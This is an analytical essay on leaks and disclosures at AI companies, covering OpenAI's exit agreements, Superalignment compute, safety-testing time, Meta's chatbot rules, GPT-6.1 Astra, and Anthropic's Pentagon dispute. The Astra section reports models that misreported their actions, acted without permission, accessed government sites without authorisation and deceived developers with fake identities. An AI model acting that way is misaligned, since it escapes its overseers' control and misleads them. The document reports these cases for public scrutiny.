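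OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The whistleblowers had anticipated this reply. They had asked the SEC to investigate the earlier agreements as well as review the company's efforts to fix them, in a passage quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stopping employees from going to regulators. The SEC does not normally confirm investigations, and it doesn't seem to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements.

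### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Researchers need compute, or computing power, for large experiments, and every team at a lab wants more of it.

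The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so members to other work. Leike explained his resignation on X under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reports that he ended by urging OpenAI's employees to change the company's culture.

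*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, who said it had never received anything close to 20% and had to rely on much smaller amounts from OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget. When the team asked for extra chips between budget meetings, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati helped make the decisions. A member of the team gave a similar account in a report that OODA Loop summarises.

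Five sources told Kahn that the problem became worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that source is right, the shortage can't have been simply a punishment for Sutskever's vote. The disagreement also makes it less likely that the sources had agreed on a story beforehand.

One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% in each of four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the second reading, OpenAI could give the team very little in its first year and still claim to be on schedule. The *New Yorker*'s 2026 investigation put the team's actual share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI had until mid-2027 to provide the rest, but disbanding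 the team made clear that these researchers would not get it.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to spending at least 20% of its computing resources on safety "across the entire company". The 2023 announcement had been about controlling superhuman AI. Safety is a broader category that can include the filters on a company's current chatbot, so the new promise was easier to keep and harder for outsiders to check.

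Kahn's sources spoke from memory, and no newspaper published a budget or a rejected request. But Leike's public statement supports their main point, and OpenAI could have released its own figures if they were wrong. Some of the sources feared losing their equity if OpenAI identified them, so the exit agreements also made it harder for reporters to establish what happened to the team. The reports did not save the team, and by August Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures from OpenAI's safety staff, including the co-founder John Schulman.

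### Time for safety testing

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into a single week. Three people familiar with the work told the paper that managers had pressed testers to finish by a launch date they had already chosen, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release.

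OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", but admitted that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the team that ran the tests, speaking anonymously, told the *Post* that a week had been enough, but called the timing "squeezed" and said OpenAI was reconsidering how it did such tests. The two sides agreed that the tests took a week but disagreed about whether that was enough. If the company approved the conversation, the representative's remarks were a plant, though an unusually candid one.

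The *Financial Times* published a similar report in April 2025, based on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said staff and outside groups now had days to assess a new model, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some testers of a new model, o3, got less than a week. OpenAI answered that it had automated many tests. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

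Automation can partly justify shorter testing periods, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that used to take a team a month. It helps less with tests in which people try to make a model do dangerous things, because they need time to think of new approaches. One former tester told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous abilities in GPT-4 had become apparent only two months into testing.

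When OpenAI released o3 a few days later, the outside evaluator METR published its own test results. METR wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple tools, so it might have underestimated the model's capabilities. METR wasn't describing OpenAI's internal tests, but its statement was independent and on the record, which made the anonymous accounts more believable.

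The accounts of both episodes still rest mainly on recollection. No one published a testing schedule or a message from a manager ordering staff to hurry. Kokotajlo had the same difficulty in June 2024, when he and other signatories of an open letter about the right to warn the public spoke to reporters. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, his one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time.

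OpenAI didn't announce longer tests after either newspaper article. If the 2024 report led to any improvement in scheduling, it hadn't satisfied the people who spoke to the *Financial Times* nine months later. The week of the second article, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Meta's chatbot rules

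Meta's chatbots drew bad publicity twice in 2025, and the company found the first round much easier to dismiss. In April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play in test conversations with its reporters, who posed as teenagers. Meta called the tests "manufactured" and said they did not reflect how people used the product, but it restricted some role-play on accounts registered to minors.

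On 14 August Reuters published extracts from Meta's rules for the people who built and trained its chatbots. Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who had received Frances Haugen's documents in 2021, had obtained a copy of the rules, which ran to more than 200 pages. They allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. It could tell a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of them was a masterpiece, though it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules also let chatbots help a user argue that black people are less intelligent than white people, and make up damaging claims about public figures as long as they added that the claims were false.

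Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had removed the passages about romance with children earlier that month, after Reuters asked about them but before the article appeared. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, called those examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". But Meta's chief ethicist and staff from its legal, policy and engineering departments had approved the rules, which one person's error in writing the examples would not explain. Stone also acknowledged that Meta had not yet changed some other passages Reuters had asked about, and the company declined to share the new version.

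Within a day, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and told Meta to hand over drafts of the rules and the names of the people responsible. Later that month, 44 state attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would hold the companies responsible for harming children. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested chatbots that act as companions: Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Snap, xAI and Character.AI.

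On 29 August, Meta announced that it was training its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance, and called these measures temporary. In October it promised controls for parents, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. By then Meta was also about to face a trial in New Mexico over the safety of children on its platforms, so the leak was probably not the only reason for the suspension.

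Reuters did not say who had supplied the rules, and readers can't tell whether the source wanted to protect children or to embarrass a manager. The motive mattered little once Meta had confirmed the text. Like the separation letter at OpenAI, written permission for romantic talk with a child was bad enough on its own, even though Meta could still have complained that Reuters had picked the worst lines from a long document.

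### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the internal test results on the record, although the news looked like a leak.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) attributes the main findings to an interview with Jain. She said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It was not always honest about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain gave the *Washington Post* a similar statement, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

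In the opening paragraphs, Zeff names no source for two other details: that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, and that OpenAI had meant to launch the model within days or weeks. Anonymous employees or OpenAI may have supplied both. Neither detail conflicts with what Jain said, and the serious claims about the model's behaviour don't depend on them.

OpenAI confirmed the decision publicly only after the *Journal* reported it (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). But Jain had already talked to Zeff, so OpenAI must have known the article was coming. An employee may have leaked the decision, and OpenAI then made Jain available to explain it, much as officials cooperated with David Sanger on his Stuxnet story. Or OpenAI may have given the *Journal* the news itself. Pozen's test slightly favours the second explanation, because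 the story matched what OpenAI's leaders were already saying in public.

In August OpenAI paused some of its work on the original Astra model, possibly the first time a frontier lab had publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The company explained its approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. A week before the *Journal*'s report, it had also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

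The timing was also convenient. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expected to attend and could now point to a model the company had voluntarily held back. The news may also have made the model sound impressive, since Jain's criticism appeared alongside the information that it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks alone.

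But the news also hurt OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, rejects the idea that the company did it for publicity. He notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI was also about to hold its annual developer conference, where it would much rather have had a new model to show. The conference could also explain the timing, because people there would have asked about the next release anyway.

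Jain's admission was also awkward for OpenAI because the company had said that same month that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Jain, its head of safety, was now saying that the next version had got worse at this. Companies seldom invent defects in their own products, so her account of why the model failed is believable, even though the news may have helped OpenAI in Washington. It is harder to know how badly the model failed, or whether OpenAI also had commercial reasons to drop it, because she gave reporters a description rather than the test results.

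Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published a report on GPT-6 Astra on the same day. It found that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Jackson quotes examples, such as creating fake identities to deceive software developers. Readers could therefore learn more about how an Astra model misbehaved from the institute's public report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use, than from news about the model OpenAI had withheld.

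### Which disclosures led to change

| Case | What the company had said | What the disclosure showed, and on what evidence | How soon it acted | Whether the change lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | Nothing publicly; after the first report, Altman said he hadn't known of the equity clause | Leavers could lose vested equity unless they agreed never to criticise OpenAI (documents) | Within a week; equal access to share sales in June | Apparently yes |
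| Superalignment computing, May 2024 | 20% of the compute it had secured, over four years | The team got far less (recollection, with public support from Leike) | It had already disbanded the team; Altman restated the promise in August | No sign that the reports led to more computing power |
| Testing time, July 2024 and April 2025 | It had not cut corners | Testers had a week or less for some models (recollection, with partial support from METR) | It said in 2024 that it was rethinking its tests, but announced no longer schedule | Testers had the same complaint in 2025 |
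| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Reporters' tests were unrealistic | Written rules allowed romantic talk with children (document) | Before publication; wider limits two weeks later | Meta tightened them further by January 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The previous model was better at staying within its authorised scope | The new one was less honest and exceeded its authority more often (Jain, on the record) | It had already decided to shelve the model | OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model |

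The two leaks that most clearly led to change revealed a company's own words. OpenAI and Meta could not deny the text, and people who knew nothing about AI could see what was wrong with it. The two reports about Meta in 2025 are a useful comparison because they concerned the same product a few months apart. Meta disputed the tests and made limited changes in April, but in August it had to disown its own rules. The comparison is imperfect because the rules mentioned much younger children and politicians were paying more attention by August.

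The cost of changing a practice may explain some of the effect attributed to documents, though. OpenAI's exit papers and Meta's rules cost little to change, whereas giving researchers a fifth of the computing power or delaying a launch by months could cost a great deal. Every leak about an expensive practice at OpenAI relied on recollection, so these cases alone can't separate the effect of documents from the effect of cost. Haugen's disclosures suggest that cost matters, since Facebook changed little about how its products worked even though she had documents. A leaked OpenAI budget might likewise have embarrassed the company without getting the Superalignment team many more chips.

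The Astra news didn't cause the decision it revealed, so it shouldn't count as a successful leak. Jain's interview may have made it harder for OpenAI to release the same model quietly a few weeks later, but nobody can observe whether it did.

A list like this also tends to overrepresent leaks that led to change. People remember the exit agreements because OpenAI gave way. If an engineer told a reporter in 2024 that a lab had ignored a test result, and the lab said nothing and coverage ended within days, hardly anyone would think to include it. If reporters published 100 leaks about AI labs and five led to a change, someone who studied only those five would conclude that leaks always work. To get a fairer estimate, a researcher would have to collect every such report from a given period and check what each company did afterwards. Even then, the researcher would miss changes that companies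 made quietly and stories that reporters dropped because a company fixed the problem when they called for comment.

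## Leaked messages in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to lift its restrictions on military use and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal weapons that act without human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons. A Pentagon spokesman said the military would let no company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions",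 according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed each other about the contract from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Emails between them became public on 30 June in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart*. Outsiders can therefore compare what reporters heard during the dispute with what the two negotiators wrote to each other.

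### Briefings from both sides

Both sides were open about their views. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that military contracts for AI services allow any lawful use. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February. News stories that winter, citing "people familiar with the matter", described how these views clashed in a private negotiation. In their emails, both men mentioned the "noise", and Amodei was unhappy about remarks by "senior administration officials".

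In a memo written on 2 March to justify the government's action against Anthropic, Michael complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" while private talks continued. His complaint covered Amodei's signed statements as well as anything anonymous, and officials had also been talking to reporters.

On 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth, a senior Pentagon official and a person familiar with the meeting told reporters what the government was threatening to do, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It might label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut the company out of sensitive military systems on the grounds that an adversary could sabotage them. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain more authority over how the military used Claude. Both sources said they were not authorised to comment publicly.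 But the official was repeating a threat that Hegseth had just made at the meeting, so by Pozen's test the disclosure was probably a plant or a pleak. Anthropic's supporters also had reason to spread the same facts, because the threat made the Pentagon look as if it was bullying the company.

That evening, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) described a conversation from early December. Michael had asked Amodei a hypothetical question about using Claude to stop a missile attack on the United States, and Amodei's answer had outraged him. The story helped the Pentagon by making Anthropic's limits sound dangerous, but that doesn't establish who supplied it.

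Some anonymous sources added very little. On 27 February The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted a person, speaking anonymously, who said Michael thought the government should have the final say over how it used the technology. By then Michael had called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex" on X under his own name (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*).

### What two chief executives told their staff

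On 26 February Altman told OpenAI's employees in a memo that he would draw the same lines as Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The memo was public by the next day, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The letter said the Pentagon was trying to divide the labs and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". News of Altman's memo seemed to make OpenAI's position known.

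Later on 27 February, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems under a contract that allowed "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said the contract also contained safeguards, so the memo may have been sincere. But anyone who had used it to predict OpenAI's actions would have been badly wrong. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI strengthened the terms within days.

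Early in March, CNBC reported on a partial transcript of a staff meeting at which Altman told employees that the military's operational decisions were not theirs to make. This is compatible with having limits in a contract, though it sounds like a retreat when read next to the memo. Because the transcript is partial, readers also cannot tell what he said before and after.

Amodei wrote to his staff on 27 February, within a few hours of three setbacks for Anthropic. President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth had announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that military contractors must stop doing business with it. OpenAI had then reached a deal with the Pentagon. Amodei's 1,600-word post went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.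 The Information published the post on 4 March.

In the post, Amodei estimated that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", arguing that a model can't tell whether a human is supervising it or whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans. He also told staff that near the end of the negotiations, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which was the use of Claude that worried Anthropic most.

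The rest was much angrier. Amodei called many of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's public statements "straight up lies". He thought the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", and because it supported AI regulation. He described OpenAI's employees as "sort of a gullible bunch". He also harshly criticized Palantir, through which Anthropic had been supplying government agencies.

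The Information made the full text of Amodei's post available, according to the description of its programme *Anthropic CEO Memo* (2026). The source chose which post to reveal, and perhaps when, but Amodei had little basis for complaining that a reporter had quoted him out of context, because readers could see the whole post.

### What the March leak did

On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of the post. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) He said it had been a difficult day, that the post did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and that it was already out of date. He wrote that Anthropic "did not leak this post nor direct anyone else to do so". TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon* (2026) reports that he told The Economist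 the post was an unpolished Slack message in the informal style he uses with employees, and that he had already apologised to contacts at the Pentagon.

Amodei wrote the post for his colleagues just after the government had turned against Anthropic and a competitor had taken its place. Five days later, officials who were still deciding what to do about Anthropic could read it, and so could OpenAI's staff. Amodei had told his employees that his main concern was how to stop Altman's account of events from convincing people at OpenAI, many of whom had signed letters supporting Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* that the insult drew complaints from several people who had been sympathetic to Anthropic.

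The post also came out at a bad moment for the negotiations. On 3 March Amodei had told an investors' conference that Anthropic would "try our very best" to settle the dispute, and some of its investors were seeking help from contacts in the administration. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* says the post put the negotiations in jeopardy. The Information, which has some interest in believing that its own scoop was important, published *Anthropic CEO’s Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise* the same day as the scoop. Its later article, *In Anthropic Feuds, the Personal Collides With the Political*, goes further and says the post "derailed talks".

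The best evidence for this view is an email that Michael sent Amodei on the morning of 4 March, with new contract language attached. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. The Information published the post that day. Amodei apologized on 5 March, and Michael then announced on X that there was no active negotiation.

The leak can't have caused the supply chain designation. Michael wrote his memo on 2 March and Hegseth signed the decision on 3 March, and the district court found nothing to suggest that the government knew about the post by then. Michael had also told Amodei in the 4 March email that he was running out of time, so the talks might have failed anyway. The judge thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public. If so, the leak may have prevented that deal, though the timing is the only real evidence for this.

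The leak did not force OpenAI to improve its contract, because OpenAI announced the stronger terms on 2 or 3 March, before the public had seen Amodei's post. In Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026), Masnick argues that the post appeared to be accurate, since OpenAI rewrote terms that Amodei had criticised. His view that Amodei apologised under pressure is better supported. Amodei distanced himself from the post as a whole but did not withdraw any particular claim about the contract or the talks.

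The government also used the post in court. On 17 March, Michael cited The Information's article about it in a sworn declaration defending the designation. The judge pointed out that the article was published a day after the decision it was supposed to help justify. Even so, Anthropic's lawyers had to deal with a message its chief executive had written for staff.

### Who could have gained

No public evidence identifies the source. More than 2,000 people had received the post, and any of them could have shown it to a friend, who could have sent it to a reporter.

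An employee who feared that Amodei would compromise might have leaked the message to try to make a deal impossible. Another might have disliked the attack on OpenAI and wanted it known. A third might have leaked it out of admiration, because Amodei's stand had been popular. Claude had briefly been the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Amodei had told staff that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes". Someone at OpenAI who obtained a copy could have used it to show colleagues what Amodei thought of them. An official who opposed a settlement would have welcomed the leak.

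Anthropic's leaders are less likely suspects because they were trying to reach an agreement, their investors wanted the dispute to calm down, and the leak forced Amodei to apologise. His denial is therefore believable as a statement about what the company authorised, but he could not know what each of his employees had done.

The five days between the post and its publication are weak evidence of the source's motive. A source who wanted to wreck the talks would have had good reason to act on 4 March. But a source with no such plan might have hesitated for a few days, or The Information might have spent that time verifying the text.

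### What the emails showed

The emails support most of what reporters had written about the substance of the dispute. Amodei kept defending the same two exceptions, and Michael kept asking for all lawful uses. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later gave a sworn account of the meeting with Hegseth, which the government did not dispute. She described the same two threats that anonymous sources had reported on the day of the meeting, and said that Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Three days after the meeting, he publicly accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal".

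The evidence also supports claims that the two sides had nearly agreed. According to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026), people at Anthropic and advisers to Amodei believed they had come very close to a deal. They had a reason to say so, since they wanted to restart the talks, but Michael's email of 4 March shows that he had also thought a deal was close. The email also supports Amodei's statement that the recent conversations had been productive. Michael's post saying that there was no active negotiation could still have been true by the time he wrote it.

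The emails are much more courteous than what the two men said elsewhere. In January Amodei told Michael that Anthropic made its proposals with "tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise. On 15 February he suggested that some of the company's intent had "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language", in an email whose opening lines appear in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). Twelve days later he told his staff that the Pentagon's behaviour over the phrase about bulk data was "very suspicious". Michael's emails were also courteous, but by the end of February he was insulting Amodei on X, and in his memo on 2 March he called Anthropic a "hostile party". The two men trusted each other less than their emails suggested, but they were still exchanging drafts, which readers of the posts alone would not have guessed.

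The widest gap concerns the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Michael wrote in his memo that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The judge found no evidence that it had asked for anything beyond its two exceptions. In a later declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. This may well be the conversation that Albergotti's source described. Michael took it as a demand for control over a military emergency, but it could equally have been an offer to relax the limit in one. A written record of the meeting might show which reading is fairer.

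The emails cannot show why the government acted as it did. In the leaked post, Amodei theorised that it was because Anthropic had not flattered Trump or given him money. The judge found that officials had punished the company for criticising them publicly, a related explanation that does not involve donations. She noted that nothing in the record described Anthropic as untrustworthy until after news of the talks became public.

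The government compiled most of the emails for the court, and Anthropic included the one from 4 March in its own filing. The collection is probably fairer than any single leak because each side had reason to include what the other would have left out, but it doesn't cover what the negotiators said by phone.

On 27 August the district court ruled the government's measures unlawful, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation in a parallel case (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October.

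### What leaks do to candour

An earlier message from Amodei to staff had also leaked, with much milder results. In July 2025 WIRED published a Slack message in which he told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He had often warned about authoritarian governments and AI, and he admitted that the decision would probably enrich dictators. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also expected critics to accuse the company of hypocrisy.

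The message was embarrassing, but Amodei had given reasons he could repeat in public. The potential investors evidently weren't too offended by the word "dictators", since Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September. The February 2026 post did more harm because it insulted people whose goodwill Anthropic needed that week.

A chief executive who writes to a large staff should expect some messages to leak. Suppose each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of passing a message to a reporter, independently of the others. A message to ten people will then leak about 1% of the time, and a message to 2,000 people about 86% of the time. The real chance depends on what the message says. Most internal messages are too dull to leak, but somebody will want to share a frank message about a public fight.

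Leaders who expect leaks can tell fewer people, put less in writing, or write each message as if it were a press release. Google cut back its staff meetings after employees leaked what Pichai said at them, and Sutskever sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email.

Amodei's public statement of 5 March omitted the weaknesses he saw in OpenAI's safeguards and the phrase the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to delete, both of which were in his internal post from the same week. He called the talks productive and wrote that Anthropic has "much more in common" with the department than differences. An engineer deciding whether to work on Anthropic's military products would have learned far more from the post. Employees who get only the public version are also less able to tell a chief executive that he has misjudged something, and in an AI lab they may be the only people who know enough to do so.

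When negotiators write less for fear of leaks, courts also have less evidence. The judge could check Michael's description of the negotiations because Michael and Amodei had conducted so much of them by email. If both had expected their messages to appear in the press, they might have negotiated more by phone, leaving the court to choose between their recollections.

The size of these effects is hard to judge. The leak about Gulf investment didn't make Amodei noticeably more careful, since seven months later he sent a much blunter message to the whole company. The second leak may have affected him more. *Anthropic CEO Apologizes to Administration Over Leaked Memo*, in The New York Sun, reports that he said it was wrong to write such a "casual" memo. Outsiders can't easily check whether he has become more guarded, because messages he decides not to send can't be leaked.

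Amodei could have told his staff about the bulk data phrase and explained why he distrusted OpenAI's safeguards without calling another company's employees gullible. But the detail about the Pentagon's offer was at least as awkward to see in print as the insult, so a leader who is worried about leaks may cut useful information along with the insults.

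## How much a selected disclosure proves

Readers could see all of Amodei's angry post, but not the other messages he had sent his staff. Someone with access to a company's files can nearly always find something that looks bad. The more the source searched to find it, the less it should change a reader's mind. Newspapers seldom report how much the source searched, often because the reporter doesn't know.

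### One message out of 200

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, and a made-up example shows what it implies for leaks. Suppose a lab with 200 internal messages about safety is either careless or careful about it, and a reader who knows little about the lab puts the chance that it is careless at 30%. Read alone, 10% of the messages would look damning at a careless lab and 2% at a careful one, since careful people also grumble, joke and make mistakes.

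Suppose a court makes the lab release one message chosen at random, and it looks damning. Out of 1,000 labs like this one, 300 would be careless, and 30 of those would produce a damning message. Of the 700 careful labs, 14 would. So 30 of the 44 labs with a damning message are careless, and the reader should now put the chance that this lab is careless at about 68%. A random message is five times as likely to look damning at a careless lab as at a careful one, so the odds that the lab is careless rise from 3:7 to 15:7.

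Now suppose that a leaker reads all 200 messages and gives a reporter a damning one. The leaker has about 20 to choose from at a careless lab and about four at a careful one. If the messages are independent of one another, the chance that a careful lab has none at all is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 2%. The leaker would therefore find one at all 300 careless labs and about 688 of the 700 careful ones. The chance that this lab is careless is 300 out of 988, still about 30%, so the reader has learned almost nothing about the lab even though the message is genuine.

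Between these extremes, the evidence weakens as the search gets longer:

| Messages the leaker read | Chance of finding a damning one at a careless lab | Chance at a careful lab | Reader's belief that the lab is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 68% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 60% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 98% | 30% |

A damning quotation is stronger evidence when it comes from an engineer who could open only one small team's messages than when it comes from an executive who could search the whole archive, even if the words are the same.

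Selected messages can still be strong evidence if there are enough of them. If the leaker produces ten damning messages out of the 200, the reader should be about 98% sure that the lab is careless, because fewer than one careful lab in a hundred would have that many. But the reader needs to know roughly how large the archive is, because a careful lab with 2,000 messages would have about 40 damning ones, and ten would again prove very little. A selected leak can also count in the lab's favor. If a hostile source has clearly read everything and the worst thing they release is one rude remark, there may not have been anything worse to find.

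The example is too simple because it treats every damning message as equally bad. A careless lab's worst message will usually be worse than a careful lab's, so the severity of a leaked message is still evidence about the lab. If hardly any careful lab would have a message as bad as the published one anywhere in its records, that message is strong evidence of carelessness, however long the leaker searched for it.

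OpenAI's directors faced a version of this problem in 2023, before anything had leaked. Sutskever testified that he included the screenshots in his memo to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". The directors had asked him only for examples that supported his complaints. They also had their own dealings with Altman, and being honest at other times wouldn't excuse a chief executive for lying. But they couldn't judge from the number of screenshots alone how unusual Altman's behaviour was among people running fast-growing companies.

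### Why a policy is stronger evidence than a chat

A company has far fewer policies and standard contracts than chat messages, so a leaker has less to choose from, and careful companies rarely approve shocking ones. Suppose each lab has 20 such documents, and each document has a 1 in 20 chance of containing something shocking at a careless lab, but a 1 in 500 chance at a careful one. A leaker who reads all 20 will find something shocking at 64% of careless labs and 4% of careful ones. If the leaker publishes such a document, a reader who thought there was a 30% chance that the lab was careless should raise that to about 88%, even though the leaker searched everything. These figures are invented too, but the result holds whenever a careful lab is very unlikely to have such a document.

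A contract also requires less interpretation than a chat message. OpenAI told departing employees in their exit papers that they could lose their equity if they didn't sign, and no surrounding conversation could have changed what that meant for someone who had to decide within 60 days. A chat message is only evidence of what somebody thought or did. A reporter who has one screenshot can't see the replies, and so may not know whether the writer was joking, angry, repeating a colleague's view to argue with it, or proposing something that a manager rejected an hour later.

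Documents have limits as evidence too. A rule shows what a company permitted or threatened, but not whether anyone acted on it. OpenAI, for example, never carried out its threat to take back vested equity. A draft policy can look just like a final one, so a reporter needs to find out whether anyone with authority approved it. Meta's chatbot rules were convincing partly because its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them.

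### What silence tells a reader

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that staying silent can reveal almost as much as confessing. In one model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable. Economists call the reasoning behind this "unravelling".

Suppose each lab tests a model for safety and gets a score from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), with each score equally likely. Everyone knows the lab ran the test. The lab can publish the true score or say nothing, but it can't lie, and it wants people to think well of the model. If every lab kept quiet, readers would assume the average score of 3, so a lab with a 4 or a 5 would do better to publish. Once those labs publish, silence implies a score between 1 and 3, which averages 2, so a lab with a 3 will publish too. Silence then implies a 1 or a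 2, which averages 1.5, so a lab with a 2 will also publish. Only a lab with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, so readers can infer that a silent lab scored 1.

The argument fails if readers aren't sure that the lab has a score, as Ronald Dye explained in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose readers think there is only a 50% chance that the lab ran the test, so a silent lab might be hiding something or might have nothing to publish. Labs with a 3 or higher then publish, while labs with a 1 or 2 stay quiet and pass for labs that never ran the test. Readers should assume that a silent lab would score about 2.6, a little worse than average. They would be right to suspect a hidden bad result, but only about two in seven silent labs would have one. If readers were 90% sure that the lab had run the test, nearly two-thirds of silent labs would be hiding the lowest score.

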